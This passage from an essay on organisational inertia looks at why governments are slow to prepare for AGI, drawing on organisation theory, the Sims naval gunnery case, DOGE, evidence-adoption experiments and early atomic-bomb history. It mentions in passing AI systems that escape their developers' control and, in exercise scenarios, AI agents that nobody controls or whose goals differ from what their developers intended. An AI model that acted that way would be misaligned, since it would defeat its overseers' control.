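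A law can also stay useful after the systems it covers have changed. A duty to report serious incidents would work as well for a model that can do three weeks' work as for one that can do two hours' work. A rule based on a fixed amount of computing power, like the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Biden's order, is more likely to become outdated, unless the legislature lets a regulator change the number without a new law.

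## Why organisations resist a change of direction

Even when a government passes a law quickly, its agencies may carry on as before. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that tried out an AI system for detecting fraud. The system identified bogus firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. But the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking and acting on such cases.

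Nobody in this example seems to have opposed catching fraudsters, but in other cases people inside an organisation work hard to stop a change. Slowness and opposition can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. A simpler procedure might have helped the tax department, but it would do little for a reformer whose superiors are trying to discredit him.

### The cost of being reliable

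*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), by the American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, gives the best-known explanation of why organisations change slowly. Customers, courts and funders want an organisation to be reliable, which means doing work of consistent quality, and accountable, which means being able to explain how it spent its money and reached its decisions. To be both, it has to do things in nearly the same way every day. This requires stable roles, rules and routines, which also make it hard to change. Unreliable and unaccountable organisations are more likely to close, so most of the survivors change slowly, even if their staff are capable and hard-working.

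Hannan and Freeman called this resistance structural inertia and defined it relative to how fast an organisation's surroundings change. An agency that needs three years to reorganise has little inertia in a field that changes over decades, but a great deal if it regulates AI, where the length of tasks that models can complete has doubled every few months.

An organisation's mission, lines of authority, basic technology and clientele are the hardest things to change. An intelligence agency can give its analysts chatbots fairly easily, but it would struggle to make American AI companies one of its main subjects, since it would need different skills and probably new legal powers. Hannan and Freeman also thought that trying to change these core features is dangerous, because it disrupts the routines that made the organisation reliable. In a study of more than a thousand Finnish newspapers, Terry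 Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) found that major changes made a newspaper more likely to close, though the added risk faded with time.

The theory fits governments less well, because a ministry cannot go bankrupt. But officials still face audits, lawsuits and scandals when their work is unreliable. A tax office that sends out wrong bills will be in the news within days, whereas nobody may ever blame it for failing to prepare for AGI. Inertia also has benefits that people with short timelines should want, because a regulator that tests AI models has to be reliable and accountable, or companies will challenge its findings in court and win.

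### How vetoes limit change

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained slow policy change by the number of veto players, meaning the people or bodies whose agreement a change requires. A new policy can replace the existing one only if every veto player prefers it, so adding another veto player can shrink the set of possible changes but never enlarge it.

Suppose a country's government has 20 days to test each new AI model before release, and that any period from 0 to 100 days is possible. Of any two periods, each veto player prefers the one closer to its own ideal.

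| Veto player added | Its ideal | Changes that everyone so far would accept |
|---|---|---|
| President | 80 days | Anything above 20 days |
| Upper house | 50 days | Between 20 and 80 days |
| Lower house | 30 days | Between 20 and 40 days |
| Constitutional council | 10 days | None |

The lower house's ideal is 30 days, so it would accept a change from the current 20 to 35, which is closer to 30, but not to 45, which is further away. The council thinks 20 days is already too long, so it blocks every increase, even though the other three veto holders all want one. Those three block any reduction, so the same vetoes would protect a good rule from repeal.

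The number of veto players matters less than how far apart their preferences are. Adding a fifth body with an ideal of 60 days to the first three would have made no difference, because it would accept anything between 20 and 40 days.

Vetoes help explain why Congress passed neither rules for frontier AI nor a law overriding the states. They explain much less about why Britain has no frontier AI bill, because ministers had the votes to pass one.

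### Sticking to known methods

Even an agency that nobody can veto may keep doing what it already does well. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March, an American organisation theorist, distinguished exploiting known methods from exploring new ones. Exploitation brings quicker and more certain rewards, so organisations tend to do too much of it.

Suppose an inspection team's usual method produces 10 units of benefit every year, while a new one has a 10% chance each year of producing 150. The new method is better on average, at 15 a year, but there is a 59% chance that it will produce nothing in its first five years. A manager whose bosses judge her on annual results would be foolish to choose it. The team also gets better at the old method, so each year it would give up more by switching.

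March also simulated an organisation whose members learned from its official beliefs while it slowly revised those beliefs to match what its best-informed members knew. When members adopted the official view quickly, the organisation ended up knowing less, because useful disagreements disappeared before anyone could learn from them. If the world kept changing, moderate staff turnover helped, even though newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. This is only a simulation, but it gives ministries a reason to hire AI specialists from outside and to avoid quickly training them to think like everyone else.

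### Fighting to stay the same

All three theories can explain resistance even when nobody dislikes the change. Donald Schön, an American philosopher who advised companies and governments, thought that organisations also resist actively. In *Beyond the Stable State* (1971) he called this "dynamic conservatism", a tendency to fight to remain the same. In his account, an organisation first ignores a threatening idea, then attacks it. If that fails, the organisation confines the idea to a small unit or makes the smallest change that will relieve the pressure. One of his cases was American services for blind people, which agencies went on designing mainly for children and working-age adults long after elderly people had become the majority of the blind population.

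A new AI office could therefore be a way to contain the issue as well as to act on it. The UK taskforce looked more like real action because it gained access to companies' models and hired people who could test them. A useful check on any such office is whether other departments have to change anything because of its findings.

Julian Birkinshaw and Jonas Ridderstråle developed the comparison with an immune system in *Fighting the Corporate Immune System* (1999), a study of about forty attempts by foreign subsidiaries to start something new, such as making a product for the whole company. Head offices turned proposals down, delayed them or kept asking for more justification. Rival divisions lobbied against them or launched competing projects. Birkinshaw and Ridderstråle attributed this opposition to a preference for ideas from the home country, suspicion of the unfamiliar and a general resistance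 to change.

Some subsidiaries got around the resistance by finding an outside customer first and seeking approval once they had results. Officials can rarely do this. An official with a plan for an AI system that escapes its developer's control, for example, has no customer who can prove that the plan works.

### William Sims and the navy's guns

*A Case Study of Innovation*, by the historian Elting Morison (1950), is a classic account of active rejection. Before 1898, a naval gunner set his gun's elevation for the estimated range and waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. He had to decide to fire slightly before they reached it, to allow for his reaction time. In 1898 Percy Scott, a British captain, noticed that one of his gunners was shooting better than the rest by moving the barrel up and down to follow the target. Scott changed the gears so that every gunner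 could do this easily. He also remounted the telescopic sight so that the recoil no longer drove it into the gunner's eye, and built a small moving target for daily practice.

William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900 and tried it on his own ship. Accuracy improved greatly. In 1899, five American ships had each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and scored two hits between them. Six years later, one gunner firing at the same range hit a 75-by-25-foot target 15 times in a minute, and half of his shots landed in a bull's-eye 50 inches square. Morison says that accuracy improved by about 3,000% in those six years but doesn't show how he calculated it. Comparing one gunner with five whole ships probably exaggerates the improvement. But the old method was clearly very inaccurate, since only 121 of the 9,500 shots the navy fired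 in the Spanish-American War hit anything.

Sims sent 13 long reports to Washington over two years. The navy's response went through three stages.

Officials in Washington did not believe the figures in Sims's first reports and filed the reports away without replying. Sims then made his language deliberately shocking and sent copies of his reports to other officers, so that Washington could no longer ignore him.

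**Rebuttal.** The head of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, replied that American equipment was as good as the British, so any poor shooting must be the fault of the ships' officers, who trained the gunners. He also said that continuous aiming was impossible, although some ships were already using it. In the bureau's tests, five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the bureau had run the tests on dry land. At sea, a heavy barrel tends to keep pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the gunner needs much less force.

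**Insults.** Officials called Sims a crack-brained egotist and accused him of falsifying evidence.

Sims, still only a lieutenant, then wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt. Late in 1902 Roosevelt brought him home and made him inspector of target practice, a post he held for the remaining six years of Roosevelt's presidency. By 1905 continuous aiming was standard practice in the US Navy, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston.

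Some obvious reasons for the resistance were that Sims was an obscure officer 8,000 miles away, that he was criticising equipment his readers had designed, and that the navy had just won a war with it. But Morison thinks the main reason was that a navy is a society built around its weapons. When the guns changed, so did ships' routines, fleet tactics and who got promoted. Gunnery officers, who had counted for little, became some of the most powerful people on board. Sims also made things worse by insulting people, because nobody could then agree with him without looking weak.

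Morison drew on the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan to suggest that no military service can reform itself without outside help. One case can't establish that, especially one in which the reformer, Sims, was right and Morison was his son-in-law. Sims was often wrong about other technical questions, and a navy that gave in whenever he was angry would have adopted his mistakes too.

### When an organisation should say no

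Most radical proposals are wrong, so organisations are often right to resist them, just as immune systems mostly attack things that are harmful. People who complain of an "immune reaction" usually assume that the rejected idea was good.

Suppose an agency receives 100 radical proposals, of which only 5 are good. Each good one would produce 10 units of benefit, and each bad one would do 2 units of harm. Adopting them all would produce 50 − 190 = −140, much worse than rejecting them all. A careful reviewer who accepts four of the five good proposals and a tenth of the bad ones would produce 40 − 19 = 21. This reviewer rejects about 86 of the 100 proposals, including one good one. The person who made that proposal would have a real grievance even though the agency's process is good.

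The Bureau of Ordnance's mistake was to reject Sims's idea without a trial on a ship, which would have been cheap and would have settled the matter. Officials who dismiss short timelines should likewise be judged on whether they have looked at evidence that could change their minds. If they have and still disagree, their organisation is working as it should. David Sacks's claim that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was part of a media operation looks more like the insults of the navy's third stage. That does not show that Coxon was right, since people also insult reformers who are wrong.

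Officials today also have a better excuse than the navy had, because Sims's method already worked on several ships, whereas nobody can demonstrate the AI of 2028 in advance. The closest substitute for a demonstration is to let agencies test current models on problems they know well, as in the classified hacking test that Trump ordered in June 2026. That test could persuade the National Security Agency's own experts in a way that a forecast from an AI company would not.

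### Rules that harden on the way down

Jennifer Pahlka, US deputy chief technology officer under Barack Obama, argued in *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity* (2024) that flexible instructions become rigid as they pass down a government hierarchy. Each layer of officials interprets them cautiously, because an auditor can punish someone for skipping a step but rarely for taking an unnecessary one.

Jennifer Pahlka's *Recoding America* (2023) gives an example from the software that controls GPS satellites. Federal guidance had encouraged agencies to use a certain kind of component for linking computer systems. By the time the guidance reached the contractors, it had become a requirement, though nobody at the top had ordered that. Engineers on the project thought the component made the software worse.

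Old rules also stay in force when new ones arrive. Pahlka describes a New Jersey official who showed legislators more than 7,000 pages of regulations on unemployment insurance. If a president told officials who work under such rules to prepare for AGI, they would probably treat the order as more paperwork. Her account also makes it less surprising that Ben Buchanan could not use AI models on government computers while he was advising the president on AI. She wants fewer mandates, and more skilled staff who are free to use their judgement.

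Bullock and colleagues consider what happens if governments fail to adapt. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that people stay free only while the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AGI could upset this balance in either direction. If companies and criminals adopt it much faster than governments do, the state may lose the ability to govern. If the state adopts it without limits, it could watch everyone and punish every minor offence.

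Automation can make enforcement harsher. In 2022 an American regulator had Tesla recall its self-driving software because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police usually let it go. Many laws work tolerably only because nobody enforces them perfectly, so an agency that automates its work without revising its rules could do real harm. This is a reason for some of the caution that frustrates reformers.

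Bullock and colleagues recommend that institutions use AI for much of their work while people keep control of important judgements. They also want governments to run local experiments and plan for several scenarios before AGI arrives. These are sensible recommendations, but Bullock and colleagues say little about how an organisation as slow as their tax department would carry them out.

### Breaking up the bureaucracy

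If old agencies cannot change, a government might do better to get rid of them. Hannan and Freeman's theory offers some support for this, since they thought change comes mostly from new organisations replacing old ones. The United States tried something similar in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project that Elon Musk initially led, dismissed staff, cancelled contracts and closed offices across the federal government.

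Some people around DOGE justified it by citing AGI. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell recalls asking someone close to DOGE whether its cuts would damage the government's ability to act. The person was unconcerned because they expected AGI by late 2026. Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the paper on the narrow corridor, separately promoted "DOGEmaxing", in which software would take over much of the state's work. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of an AI Coup* quotes Thomas Shedd, a senior technology official, telling his staff that a smaller government was a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". DOGE also built an AI tool that it hoped would help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, according to Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025).

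AGI was only one of many motives, and probably a minor one. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell himself doubts that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, got his ideas from reading about AI.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, object that this plan misunderstands what officials do. Officials at every level carry out orders, but they also have to choose between goals that nobody can measure on one scale. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against immediately helping unemployed people. No calculation could have found the right balance, because the question was political. In their view, the plan overlooks such choices because it assumes that a bureaucracy only carries out the leader's orders, that part of the message is lost at each level, and that AI agents would be better because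 they would do exactly as they were told.

This argument shows that AI could not remove politics from administration, but not that AI would make political choices worse, since human officials have no formula for them either. Farrell and Shalizi's argument about unusual cases is stronger. A good official learns something about the policy from an unforeseen case, while a statistical model trained to do well on average may apply the usual answer with unjustified confidence. They think this will remain true of any AGI descended from current systems, but that is much harder to know.

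They also treat the paper by Bullock and colleagues as a milder version of the case for replacing officials with AGI. The paper does describe agencies that consist of a single AI system, but it also warns that such systems could put control in very few hands, and it recommends human oversight. Anyone following its recommendations would not start by dismissing the people who could provide that oversight.

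The plan's timing was bad even for someone who fully believed the forecast. If AI could replace an expert in late 2026, dismissing her in early 2025 instead of waiting until the replacement worked would save less than two years' salary. Her agency would also lose her before the months when it needed her most, when it had to decide whether the new system was safe to rely on. And if the forecast was wrong, the government would have lost someone who might take years to replace.

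The cuts removed some of the people best able to help. In February 2025 the administration dismissed thousands of employees who were on probation, because they had fewer legal protections. Many of the AI specialists hired in 2023 and 2024 were on probation. Twenty-one technologists resigned that month from the office that had become DOGE, saying they would not use their skills to damage public services. On 1 March the administration closed 18F, a team that helped agencies build and buy software. The AI Safety Institute survived. There seems to be no reliable count of how many AI specialists left the government altogether.

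DOGE's cuts may also have given remaining staff who had merely been slow to adopt AI a reason to resist it. The Jackpot's *How DOGE’s Modernization Mission May Have Inadvertently Undermined Federal AI Adoption* suggests that fear of surveillance and job losses may have led officials to delay or quietly block AI projects. Officials can often wait for technology specialists to leave, because many join the government for only a few years.

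Farrell distinguishes DOGE from reformers who, much like Pahlka, want to give officials more freedom to solve problems. Roosevelt instead kept the Bureau of Ordnance, overruled it on one question, and gave the officer who understood that question six years in a job whose results anyone could count. A president who took short timelines seriously could do the same for a few AI specialists without waiting for Congress, although it would be harder to agree on which results to count.

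## Experiments and exercises with officials

Experiments can come closer than case histories to showing what officials would have done with better evidence or a plan that was easier to carry out, because researchers decide at random who gets the evidence and then compare what the two groups do. Most of the useful experiments concern small matters such as tax letters, where ideology or fear of China is unlikely to be the reason officials fail to act on good evidence.

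### What 30 cities did with their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials run by departments in 30 American cities between 2015 and 2019. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, helped the cities test changes to letters, postcards and emails, such as a simpler demand for an unpaid fine. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had used any of the tested messages since its trial.

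The city had adopted the messages it tested in 20 of the 73 cases (27%). That is low given the favourable conditions. City staff had helped design the messages, any legal or political objections had come up before the trial, and sending the messages cost very little. Staff had not forgotten the results either. Of the 15 who mentioned them years later, 14 remembered them correctly.

The strength of the evidence had little effect on whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 25% of the messages that had achieved nothing or made things worse, and 30% of those with a positive and statistically significant effect. Whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial mattered far more. Cities kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) where they had, but in only 6 of 52 (12%) where the message was new. The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics, to predict the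 results, and these forecasters expected a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 55.

Combining the published percentages gives the number of messages that cities adopted in each group. A "clear success" means a positive and statistically significant effect.

| | Clear success | No clear success |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Message was new | 1 of 23 (4%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |

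Evidence seems to have mattered a good deal when the city already had a letter to put it in. Without one, cities dropped 22 of 23 proven successes. (The 17% beside that 4% could easily be chance.)

A city has to make two decisions about a new message, whether to send anything and how to word it. For an existing letter, the city made the first decision long ago and staff already send it as part of their work, whereas no one is assigned to keep sending a new message after its trial. Cities that didn't adopt a new message sent nothing afterwards, so they weren't rejecting the wording. Printing costs don't explain why cities adopted new messages less often than changes to existing letters, because the gap was just as large for online messages. It also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. They attribute the gap to organisational inertia, much as Hannan and Freeman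 would.

Although the trials were randomised, which messages were new was not decided at random. Departments that already write to residents may differ from the others in unmeasured ways. The result about existing messages is therefore a correlation, though a large one that remained after many statistical controls.

The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt a successful message. The most popular answer was for senior people to make it a priority, while reminders and stronger evidence came last. One employee said that if a manager doesn't expect staff to do this work, "it falls off their priority list". Across all 73 trials, the cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

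### Telling mayors about research

The best evidence that information alone can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in 2016. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and did not invite the other 937. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used reminders.

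About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group did. Attending raised the chance by about 10 percentage points, a large effect for a 45-minute session. It also made beliefs about the letters more accurate, even among tax officials who had not attended, so they had apparently learned the information from the mayors or the mayors' printed briefs.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval from about zero to 21. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so inviting 100 mayors changed policy in about four municipalities. If a third of the 38 who attended would have used reminders anyway, as a third of the uninvited mayors did, then the session changed policy for about 4 of the other 26, or roughly one in seven.

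Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, simple and politically harmless, and they warn that better beliefs may not lead as readily to harder policies. They also can't rule out that a recommendation alone, from an organisation the mayors trusted, would have worked as well as the research. A Brazilian mayor can order reminder letters without the legislative approval that a president would need to license AI developers.

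The Brazilian and American results conflict less than they seem to. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had a larger effect in municipalities that were already writing to taxpayers, although they could also explain the data another way.

### How officials weigh new evidence

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, those shown the result moved their guesses a good way towards it, and further if the study had a large sample. About a quarter did not change their guesses.

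Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured such changes in more detail. They recruited 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and by video call, though only 21% were policymakers. The rest were aid staff and researchers. They describe each change of mind with a simple formula:

new belief = old belief + *k* × (evidence − old belief)

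If an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, sees a study that found 4, and moves halfway towards the study's result (a *k* of 0.5), her new estimate is 3. Her *k* should be higher when the evidence is precise or when she was unsure to begin with.

Vivalt and Coville showed participants imaginary results that were on average better or worse than they had expected, again at random. Participants gave more weight to good news, with a *k* about 0.17 higher. But many answers implied a *k* below zero or above one, which is hard to interpret. Among the other answers, the difference was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news, so it may not be general among officials.

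Participants also paid too little attention to how precise a result was, though this finding depends on which answers are included. In a simulation with six new studies, a typical participant would end up estimating an effect of 4.5 points, when correct reasoning would give 4.1. Her estimate would be nearly right, but the range she thought plausible would be 31% too narrow, making her much too confident. The policymakers had started out more confident than the researchers, though they knew less about the programmes.

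This is relevant to AI because METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain. An official who hears "16 hours" and ignores the error bars may be far too sure of how quickly AI is improving. Participants responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, so it may help to tell officials how few long tasks METR's figures rely on. It's less clear which way a preference for good news would push officials. Someone hoping for economic growth may welcome evidence of fast progress, while someone worried about jobs may welcome a disappointing model.

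A politician can believe the evidence and still prefer to leave things alone. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared the answers of incumbent politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with those of citizens on a set of decision tasks. In one task, a government loan scheme for small businesses had failed to recover its money, and participants had to decide whether to extend it. Politicians extended it far more often than citizens did, even when the losses were larger. They were also more likely to choose an option when the question presented it as existing policy.

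Sheffer and Loewen described the study for general readers in *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018). They wrote that politicians strongly preferred immediate benefits to later ones, especially if an election would take place during the wait. Preparing for AGI is unattractive because it departs from existing policy and brings no visible benefit for years. But the same biases would help protect preparations that already exist. A government that has paid for an AI testing institute will probably be reluctant to close it, even if the institute achieves little.

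Sheffer and colleagues varied the size of the loss and the wording at random, so they can conclude that the wording changed politicians' choices. Their comparison with citizens is weaker, because politicians differ from citizens in many other ways. Extending a programme may also be a sensible career move rather than a mistake, if the politician knows that cancelling it would anger the people who use it. *The Biases of Policymakers* used similar tasks with staff of the World Bank and the UK's aid department, and also found sunk-cost and framing biases, along with more risk aversion in policy decisions. Risk aversion does not necessarily favour waiting, though, since some officials would consider it riskier to have no AI rules.

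### Emails about AI to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested how to interest legislators in AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. According to a summary of the study in The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

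The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so the two were about equally effective. These increases are relative. For example, if 10% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the share to 13.4%. The experiment did not measure votes or bills, and the person who clicked may often have been an aide.

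Stories therefore had no clear advantage over facts, which is some evidence against Salvaggio's suggestion that science fiction helps advocates win lawmakers over. Emails about ethics also did as well as those about competition. If lawmakers do favour competition over protection, as Clark and the AI Now Institute complain, that preference must come later, when they decide on spending or laws. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, so legislators without an AI record may be the easiest to reach.

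An experiment on short timelines would have to go further. Researchers could brief a random half of a group of officials on the forecasts and the reasons to doubt them, then check a year later who had written a plan, requested money or moved staff. Senior officials will take part in such studies. A study of 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan, which DellaVigna and colleagues list in their review of earlier work, provided AI training and measured support for using AI in policy.

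Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Researchers need about 360 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who act, and Congress has only 535 members. If 38% of those invited turned up, as in Brazil, the difference between the groups would shrink to about 4 points and each group would need well over 2,000 people. Researchers could run a study that large with state legislators or city managers, but not with presidents.

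A campaign's results are hard to interpret without a comparison group. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI had briefed many politicians, but some of the signers would probably have agreed without a briefing, and signing a statement carries little risk for a backbencher.

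### Playing through the arrival of AGI

In a tabletop exercise, people play presidents, ministers and company heads and work through an imagined crisis. RAND has used a format called "The Day After" since the 1990s, at first for nuclear weapons and cyberattacks and more recently for AGI. Players handle two stages of a future crisis, then return to the present and discuss what the government should do to prepare. In one AGI scenario, they advise the US president during a wave of cyberattacks and have to work out whether the attacks come from a foreign state or from AI agents that nobody controls.

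The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027*. Its game begins when AI is close to automating AI research. Someone plays the AI systems, whose goals may differ from what their developers intended.

In a third game, Intelligence Rising, facilitators divide the players into teams that represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. In each round, the teams negotiate, choose policies and decide which technologies to develop. They can announce some actions and keep others secret. The facilitators roll dice to decide whether uncertain efforts succeed, then describe how the world has changed, and the next round starts from there. The game usually ends when a team builds AI powerful enough to transform the world, or when time runs out. Afterwards the players discuss what they did and why.

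*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw in 43 of these games over four years. Races to build AI were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. The designers concluded that good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

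These patterns are suggestive, but they partly reflect the rules of the game. If a team can develop AI faster by spending less on safety, and the other teams can't see what it spends, most groups will race. They might race much less if inspections were cheap and reliable. The designers would have to randomly assign players to games with and without such inspections to find out how much the rules matter. The published account instead reports what facilitators noticed in games that they or their colleagues had helped to design.

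The players are also a poor substitute for a real cabinet. They have volunteered for a day about powerful AI, so they are probably more interested in it than most officials. None of them can lose an election or a budget over their decisions in the game. Above all, the facilitator has told them that AGI is arriving, which removes the disbelief and competing priorities that might stop a real government from acting. A game can therefore show what people do once they accept the premise, but little about whether they would accept it in office.

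Exercises are better at finding gaps. A single session can show, without any statistics, that nobody knows who can order a data centre to shut down, or that two agencies each expect the other to call the company. Someone still has to fix the problem afterwards.

In July 2004 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Hurricane Pam, a five-day exercise in which officials planned for a severe hurricane that flooded New Orleans, killed tens of thousands of people and left others stranded by the water. FEMA then cancelled most of the follow-up sessions for lack of money, and the plan was still unfinished when Katrina hit 13 months later. The officials had found the scenario credible enough to spend a week on it, but finishing the plan was not a high enough priority to pay for.

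A government could easily test whether AI exercises do better. It could offer places to 200 officials, let a random 100 take part first, and compare how many in each group had revised an emergency plan before the second group's turn. With 100 officials in each group, the test would detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 20% to 40%, but an exercise that takes a whole day of senior officials' time ought to have a large effect.

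### Small measures and a national change of course

In these experiments, action was the hardest of the three steps. Most officials revised their beliefs, if imperfectly, when they saw evidence. City staff had already agreed to test the messages and often knew the results, yet the cities stopped using almost every new message that had been shown to work. Priority and action are hard to separate here, because a manager who makes something a priority also assigns someone to do it, which city employees thought was what they needed most.

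Officials are probably harder to convince about AGI than about tax letters, which researchers had already tested in several countries. The experiments also involved policies that threatened no powerful interests. They suggest that convincing officials is not enough even when the policy is easy, but they can't show how much harder each step becomes when the policy is expensive and companies object.

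Cheap measures have better prospects when they are attached to something the government already does. A cybersecurity agency could add questions about AI agents to its existing incident form. A ministry could put an AI scenario into its annual emergency exercise, and a procurement office could ask for safety test results whenever it renews a contract. Officials can reverse all of these if short timelines prove wrong. A one-off AI project with borrowed staff may end when they go back to their normal jobs. Britain's taskforce avoided this by becoming a permanent institute with its own staff and budget.

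Such measures can replace only part of a national change in policy. Suppose a package of small additions would remove 3% of the loss from powerful AI and has a 67% chance of lasting, while a new licensing and inspection system would remove 20% and has a 12% chance. The 67% and 12% come from the city letters, and nobody knows whether they apply to AI policy. The expected reductions are 2.0% and 2.4%, so the small package does nearly as well on average and costs far less, but it would leave 97% of the loss even if all of it lasted.

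RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy contains both small and large measures. An agency can test current models or write a crisis plan within its existing routines, but verifying an agreement with China requires equipment, inspectors and legal powers that no agency normally has. Small measures can shorten the lead time for large ones, but they can't supply the legal powers. A government that may need to slow AI development quickly therefore still has to persuade its legislature to grant those powers in advance.

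## Three earlier warnings and how fast governments acted

Researchers cannot run experiments on how governments treat grave warnings, so the evidence comes from history. The US government took more than two years to start seriously pursuing an atomic bomb. In 2020 the British government imposed a lockdown about eight weeks after its first emergency meeting on Covid-19, a delay that a public inquiry considers far too long. The US government repaired its computers in time for the year 2000, though at least one economist thinks most of the worldwide spending on that problem achieved little.

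### Uranium, 1939 to 1942

In January 1939 physicists in the United States learned that two German chemists had split the uranium atom. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms. The resulting chain reaction can run a power station if it is slow, or explode as a bomb if it is fast enough.

Physicists approached the government within weeks. In March, George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi to brief the Navy, which expressed interest and asked for updates. That year, Fermi himself saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), a history from the US Department of Energy.

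Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, was far more worried. His main fear was that Germany would get the bomb first. In August he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt, but Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, could not present the letter until 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal and wondered where the money would come from, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next morning. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, Roosevelt (1939) said he had convened a board to investigate the matter thoroughly.

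| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 1939 | Einstein and Szilard write to Roosevelt |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt sets up the Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs |
| February 1940 | The Army and Navy provide $6,000 |
| June 1940 | Vannevar Bush's new research committee takes over the work |
| November 1940 | Columbia gets the first contract from Bush's committee, for $40,000 |
| May and July 1941 | Two scientific reviews promise no bomb soon |
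| July 1941 | A British committee concludes that a bomb is practicable |
| 9 October 1941 | Bush takes the British findings to Roosevelt |
| 6 December 1941 | Bush's deputy announces an "all out" effort |
| June 1942 | Roosevelt approves full production |

Briggs ran the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, and the committee's other official members were an Army officer and a Navy officer. In its first report, on 1 November 1939, the committee described an atomic bomb as a possibility and recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for experiments. The $6,000 for materials arrived more than three months later. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, the scientists had spent only about $3,200 of it by November 1940.

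Briggs's committee had reasons for its delays. When it met in April 1940, members had heard that a large part of a Berlin research institute was now working on uranium. They still made no definite recommendation, because Columbia was about to finish measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The result came within weeks and was encouraging. Waiting for it was sensible, and waiting for the next result would have been too, but a government can lose a year through short waits that each look sensible.

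The committee also had no existing programme to add uranium to. Goldberg (1995) notes in *Big Science* that before the war the federal government funded almost no scientific research outside agriculture and some medicine. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while one radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. Giving radar more money was not obviously a mistake, since radar could already detect aircraft.

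### What released the money

Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, met Roosevelt in June 1940 and in less than ten minutes won approval for a National Defense Research Committee to organise science for the coming war. He removed the military officers from the Uranium Committee and, for security reasons, barred foreign-born scientists from joining it. This excluded Szilard and Fermi, though one member kept consulting two other refugees.

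The new organisation alone did not speed up the work much. In early 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading nuclear physics laboratory at Berkeley, complained that Briggs was too slow. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The Academy reported in May that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and a second review in July found no prospect of immediate applications. Bush wanted something that would help win a war, so he held back. His deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, admitted in September that he had argued for shelving uranium work until the war was over (quoted in Nuclear Museum, 2014).

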